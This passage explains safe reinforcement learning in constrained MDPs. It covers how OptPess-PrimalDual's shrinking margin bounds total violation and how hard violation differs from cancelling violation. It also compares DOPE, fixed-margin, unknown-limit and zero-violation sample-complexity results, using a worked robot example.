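SOOPER's guarantee comes from switching to a policy that is already safe. For small problems, the multiplier can also provide a guarantee if the algorithm adds a large enough margin to the estimated cost whenever it updates λ. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that with such a margin, the OptPess-PrimalDual algorithm keeps the total violation below a fixed amount, however long training lasts.

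### Regret and total violation

The proof covers problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, in which each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1. The agent starts without knowing the rewards, costs or transition probabilities. It has no neural networks and estimates all three from tables of what it has seen. Before each episode k it chooses a policy π_k, and after K episodes two totals measure how well it has done:

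regret = sum over episodes of (expected reward of the best safe policy − expected reward of π_k)

violation = max(0, sum over episodes of (expected cost of π_k − d))

If regret over K episodes grows as √K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Earlier algorithms by Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta let both regret and total violation grow as √K, so a hundred times as many episodes allowed ten times the violation. OptPess-PrimalDual keeps the √K growth in regret but limits total violation to a constant.

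### A low cost estimate and a shrinking margin

To choose a policy, the algorithm uses optimistic estimates, which encourage exploration as they do in ORAC. It raises each estimated reward and lowers each estimated cost by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. If R̃ and C̃ are a policy's estimated reward and cost per episode, the policy update maximises

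R̃ − (λ_k/η_k)(C̃ − d)

The scale η_k grows as √k, so the price of a unit of cost is λ_k/η_k. The multiplier update is

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + C̃(π_k) + ε_k − d)

The margin ε_k is approximately 5H²√(S³A log(k/δ′)/k), where δ′ is a small constant that depends on the permitted probability of failure. Adding ε_k to the cost has the same effect as lowering the limit to d − ε_k. Because ε_k shrinks as k grows, the limit is strictest at the start. All the pessimism is in this margin, whereas CAL uses its ensemble bound in both the policy and the multiplier updates.

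### A run with and without the margin

The robot with a shortcut (reward 20, cost 40) and a detour (reward 14, cost 10) shows how the margin works. Suppose both cost estimates are too low by 6/√k, the margin is 10/√k and η_k is 25√k. OptPess-PrimalDual computes the best policy from scratch for the current cost weight λ/η_k, so the robot takes one route for a whole episode. It takes the shortcut while this weight is below 0.2, which means while λ is below 5√k. The excess is the true cost minus 25, summed over the episodes so far.

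| Episode | Switching level 5√k | No margin: λ, route | Excess so far | With margin: λ, route | Excess so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0, shortcut | 15 | 0, shortcut | 15 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 9.0, detour | 0 | 19.0, detour | 0 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 0, shortcut | 15 | 6.8, shortcut | 15 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 11.5, detour | 0 | 24.1, detour | 0 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 0, shortcut | 15 | 11.1, shortcut | 15 |
| 6 | 12.2 | 12.3, detour | 0 | 27.9, detour | 0 |
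| 7 | 13.2 | 0, shortcut | 15 | 14.6, detour | −15 |
| 8 | 14.1 | 12.7, shortcut | 30 | 1.1, shortcut | 0 |

In episode 7, the margin has kept λ high enough that the robot takes a second detour in a row. Without the margin, the excess reaches 150 after 100 episodes and 1,680 after 10,000. With it, the excess is −30 after 100 episodes and −300 after 10,000, so the violation is zero at both points. Even with the extra detours, the robot's average reward over 10,000 episodes is 16.994, compared with 17 for the best safe policy.

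### Why the total stays bounded

Each multiplier update adds at least C̃ + ε_k − d to λ. Summing the updates over K episodes gives

sum of (C̃ − d) ≤ λ_{K+1} − sum of ε_k

The true cost exceeds the estimate by some error, so

sum of (true cost − d) ≤ sum of (true cost − C̃) + λ_{K+1} − sum of ε_k

In the robot example, the estimation errors add up to about 12√K, λ ends near 5√K, and the margins add up to about 20√K. The excess is therefore about −3√K with the margin and 17√K without it.

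Liu and colleagues choose ε_k so that the same subtraction works in general. Let B = H²√(S³AK log(K/δ′)). With high probability, the estimation errors total at most 8B plus terms that grow more slowly, and λ is at most 4H²√K plus a constant. The margins total about 10B. With at least two states and two actions, 4H²√K is less than 2B, so the margins cancel every term that grows with K and leave only a constant.

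### What the safe policy contributes

The proof assumes that some policy has an expected cost c₀ strictly below d. The agent must know c₀, which sets the scale η_k, but it doesn't need to know the policy.

This assumption stops λ from growing too fast. Once ε_k falls below half the gap d − c₀, the safe policy meets even the tightened limit with a margin. A high λ then leads the algorithm to a policy with a low estimated cost, and λ falls again.

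The gap also limits the reward lost to the margin ε. The cost of the robot's detour is 15 below the limit, so replacing a fraction ε/15 of the best policy's episodes with detours lowers the average cost by ε. Each replaced episode loses 3 in reward, so the average loss is 0.2ε. In general, the loss is at most εH/(d − c₀). The margins shrink as 1/√k, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the losses add up to roughly √K.

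The constants are very large, however. For a small problem with ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode, d = 6, c₀ = 1 and a 1% chance of failure, the published formula keeps ε_k above d for about the first billion episodes, so λ rises in every one of them whatever the agent does. The margin takes about 6.4 billion episodes to fall below half the gap, and the agent could exceed the limit in all of them without contradicting the theorem. In practice, an engineer would have to use a much smaller margin and give up the guarantee.

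### Safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones

The violation is the positive part of a sum, so an episode with a cost of 10 offsets one with a cost of 40. With the margin, the robot still takes the shortcut in 4,990 of 10,000 episodes, compared with 5,056 without it, and exceeds the limit by 15 each time.

The stricter measure, called hard or strong violation, adds up only the excesses:

hard violation = sum over episodes of max(0, expected cost of π_k − d)

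By this measure, the two runs score 74,850 and 75,840. The margin that removed all the ordinary violation reduced the hard violation by only 1.3%. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, note that hard violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, as it does here, even when ordinary violation is zero.

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces the problem to oscillation, which keeps individual policies from nearly meeting the limit. Cancellation, where runs under the limit offset runs over it, is harmless for a delivery company with a monthly energy budget, but not for a robot that might injure someone, because a later safe run doesn't make up for a collision.

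Even zero hard violation limits only each policy's *expected* cost, not the cost of its worst episodes.

### Primal-dual guarantees without cancellation

In the experiments of *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), plain primal-dual algorithms could build up losses in proportion to the number of episodes when good episodes were not counted as offsetting bad ones. Versions with a regularised Lagrangian, which adds terms to damp oscillation in the policy and the multiplier, avoided this growth. Such losses arise only where reward conflicts with the constraint, because otherwise the limit is easy to meet.

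*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) combines regularisation with a decaying safety margin and proves that hard violation stays nearly constant. The proof tracks the distance between the current policy and multiplier and the solution of the regularised problem. Regularisation shrinks this distance at every update, while the step size and estimation errors add to it. A shrinking margin like the one in OptPess-PrimalDual can therefore also control hard violation once the policy settles.

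Another approach is to stop safe episodes from lowering the penalty. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) does this with a multiplier update that adds up only positive estimated violations. If the robot's algorithm adopted this change alone, without a margin, the robot would take the shortcut in only about 34 of 10,000 episodes. Its hard violation would drop to about 510, but its average reward would be barely above 14, because it would almost always take the detour instead of mixing the routes. The published algorithm also changes the policy update.

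### Putting the pessimism in the cost estimate

An agent that starts with a safe policy can avoid violations from the first episode. OptPess-LP, the other algorithm from Liu and colleagues, raises each estimated cost by (1 + HS)β, where β is the statistical uncertainty after n visits. It then solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose expected cost is within the limit under the raised estimates.

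At first, no policy may qualify, so the agent follows the known safe policy until that policy's pessimistic cost estimate falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d. Policies close to it then qualify too, and the set grows as the agent collects data. With high probability, no policy the agent uses has an expected cost above d, so there are no violations for lower-cost episodes to offset.

The initial phase can be long. In a problem with ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, planned for a million episodes with a 1% chance of failure, the pessimistic estimate still adds about 5.5 to the cost of an action that has been tried 10,000 times, although no step can cost more than 1.

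*DOPE* (2021), a later method by Bura and colleagues, tightens the added cost. Like OptPess-LP, it first follows a safe baseline and then solves for a policy that is safe under pessimistic costs. It is optimistic about rewards and transition probabilities, and it can choose any transition probabilities consistent with the data. The added cost is large enough to cover that choice.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces the added cost further with an algorithm called DOPE+. To cover errors in the transition probabilities, DOPE assumes that a wrong prediction of the next state could change the future cost by as much as H, the number of steps per episode. DOPE+ uses the variance of the future cost instead, because this variance can't be large at every step of an episode. This replaces a factor of 2H in the added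 cost with 8√H. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the factor falls from 2,000 to about 253.

The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors and gives each method's regret for large K, with G for the gap d − c₀.

| Method | Regret | Violation | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual | (H³/G)√(S³AK) | Constant, with cancellation | The cost c₀ |
| OptPess-LP | (H³/G)√(S³AK) | Zero in every episode | A safe policy and its cost |
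| DOPE | (H³/G)√(S²AK) | Zero in every episode | A safe policy and its cost |
| DOPE+ | (H^2.5/G)√(S²AK) | Zero in every episode | A safe policy and its cost |

No algorithm can achieve regret lower than H^1.5√(SAK), even without a constraint. If the gap is a fixed share of H, the regret of DOPE+ grows with H at the same rate as this lower bound and exceeds it only by a factor of √S.

The improvement is clear only with very large amounts of data, because the added cost in DOPE+ has other terms. One of them contains 10,000H²S² divided by the number of visits. In the ten-state problem, it falls below 1 only after about 60 billion visits to the same state, action and step.

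### A fixed margin

An engineer who cares only about the final policy can use a constant margin. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) tightens the limit by a fixed κ, set in advance in proportion to 1/√T for T samples. Tightening lowers the reward by at most κ/φ, where φ is how far some safe policy stays below the limit.

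One algorithm with a pessimistic multiplier update finds a policy within ε of the best reward, with zero expected violation, using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². The best earlier model-free method with zero violation needed a number proportional to 1/ε⁵. At ε = 0.1, these factors are 100 and 100,000. However, the newer method needs a simulator that can start from any state and action, while the older one does not. The expectation also averages over training runs, so a single run could still produce a policy that exceeds the limit.

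Bai and colleagues compared a margin of κ = 0 with a positive margin over 100 runs of each test. In a 15 × 15 gridworld where the quickest way through a wall was a forbidden cell, the positive margin improved compliance substantially and lowered the reward only slightly. In a simulated queue, the algorithm settled just outside the limit without a margin and inside it with one, at a similar reward. These tests isolate the effect of the margin better than most deep-learning ablations because nothing else changes.

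The group's earlier paper, *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021), introduced the fixed margin for ordinary rewards and costs. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy* (2022) extended it to policies with general parameters, which is closer to how neural policies work.

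### When the limit itself is unknown

A self-driving car that enters a country with unfamiliar traffic rules may have to learn its safety limits as it drives. For this problem, *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) proposes SPOT, a primal-dual algorithm that estimates the limit from a window of recent noisy observations. Old data drop out of the window, but the window grows with the number of episodes, so the estimate still becomes more precise.

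The multiplier update can use either the strict or the lenient end of the cost limit's confidence interval. If the estimated limit is 25 ± 4, the strict end is 21 and the lenient end is 29. Using the strict end tightens the limit most when data are scarce, as in OptPess-PrimalDual.

But SPOT's violation can grow as √T over T episodes with either version, and its violation measure also lets safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. The likely reason for this growth is that the strict limit accounts only for uncertainty about the limit itself. The estimates of the policy's safety remain optimistic, and nothing offsets their errors, whereas Liu and colleagues' margin is large enough to cover them.

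Zuo and He conclude that strict limits reduce violations and increase regret. Their bounds support the claim about regret more clearly than the claim about violations. One of the main terms in the strict version's regret bound has an extra factor of √(SA), while the two violation bounds are similar, and with several constraints one term is larger for the strict version. Upper bounds don't show which version violates less in practice, so an experiment would be more informative.

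### The price of demanding zero violation

How much more data does an agent need if its final policy may not exceed the limit at all? Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, answer this for agents that learn from ordinary episodes. To find a policy within ε of the best reward, their algorithm needs, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

- SAH³/ε² episodes if the policy may exceed the limit by ε
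- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes if it may not exceed the limit

Here ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost of any policy. The first number matches the lower bound for problems without constraints, so a constraint makes the problem barely harder if small violations are acceptable. The second matches a lower bound that holds even for agents with a simulator.

Requiring zero violation therefore multiplies the number of episodes by H²/ζ². For a robot with 1,000 steps per episode and a cost limit of 25, ζ can't exceed 25 because costs are never negative, so the factor is at least 1,600.

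This factor comes from the margin. Each unit of tightening can reduce reward by up to H/ζ, so the margin must be at most ζε/(2H) to keep the loss within ε/2. With ζ = 25 and ε = 10, that is 0.125 unsafe steps per episode. The agent has to estimate the cost to about this precision, and the number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the required precision. When small violations are acceptable, the algorithm instead loosens the limit by ε/2.

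Zero violation here applies to the policy that the algorithm returns, a mixture that picks one of the training policies at random for each episode. Its cost is therefore the average of theirs. For the robot, the mixture could be a coin toss between always taking the shortcut and always taking the detour. It meets the limit, although one of its two policies does not. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) instead seeks a guarantee for the last policy, which an engineer would normally deploy.

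### Which assumptions fail for neural critics

The guarantees for table-based methods depend on visit counts. A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the counts would stay at 0 or 1 and the margin would never shrink. Deep-learning methods often use disagreement between critics instead, which indicates the error less reliably.

The proofs also need confidence intervals that hold for every state and action at once, which an ensemble of critics does not guarantee. With such intervals, the bound on the estimation errors remains valid even though the algorithm picks policies because their estimated cost is low.

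OptPess-PrimalDual computes the exact best policy for the current multiplier λ by working backwards through the episode. Training updates a neural policy with small gradient steps and may get stuck before reaching the best policy. If a high λ doesn't reliably produce a policy with a low estimated cost, the argument that λ stays bounded fails.

The existence of a known safe policy is sometimes the easiest assumption to meet. For a robot among fixed obstacles, standing still has a known cost of zero, but if the obstacles move, they could still hit it.

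Zhou and colleagues study a setting closer to deep learning, with continuous states and features that the algorithm has to learn. For the policies their algorithm returns, hard violation grows as √K and regret as K^(3/4). If the totals include the random actions needed to learn the features, both grow as K^(7/8). The proof requires a finite list of candidate models that contains the true one, and a way to sample states by repeatedly restarting the environment. They also ran a neural version on Safety Gym, but it only approximates the algorithm in the theorem, so the bounds don't apply to it.
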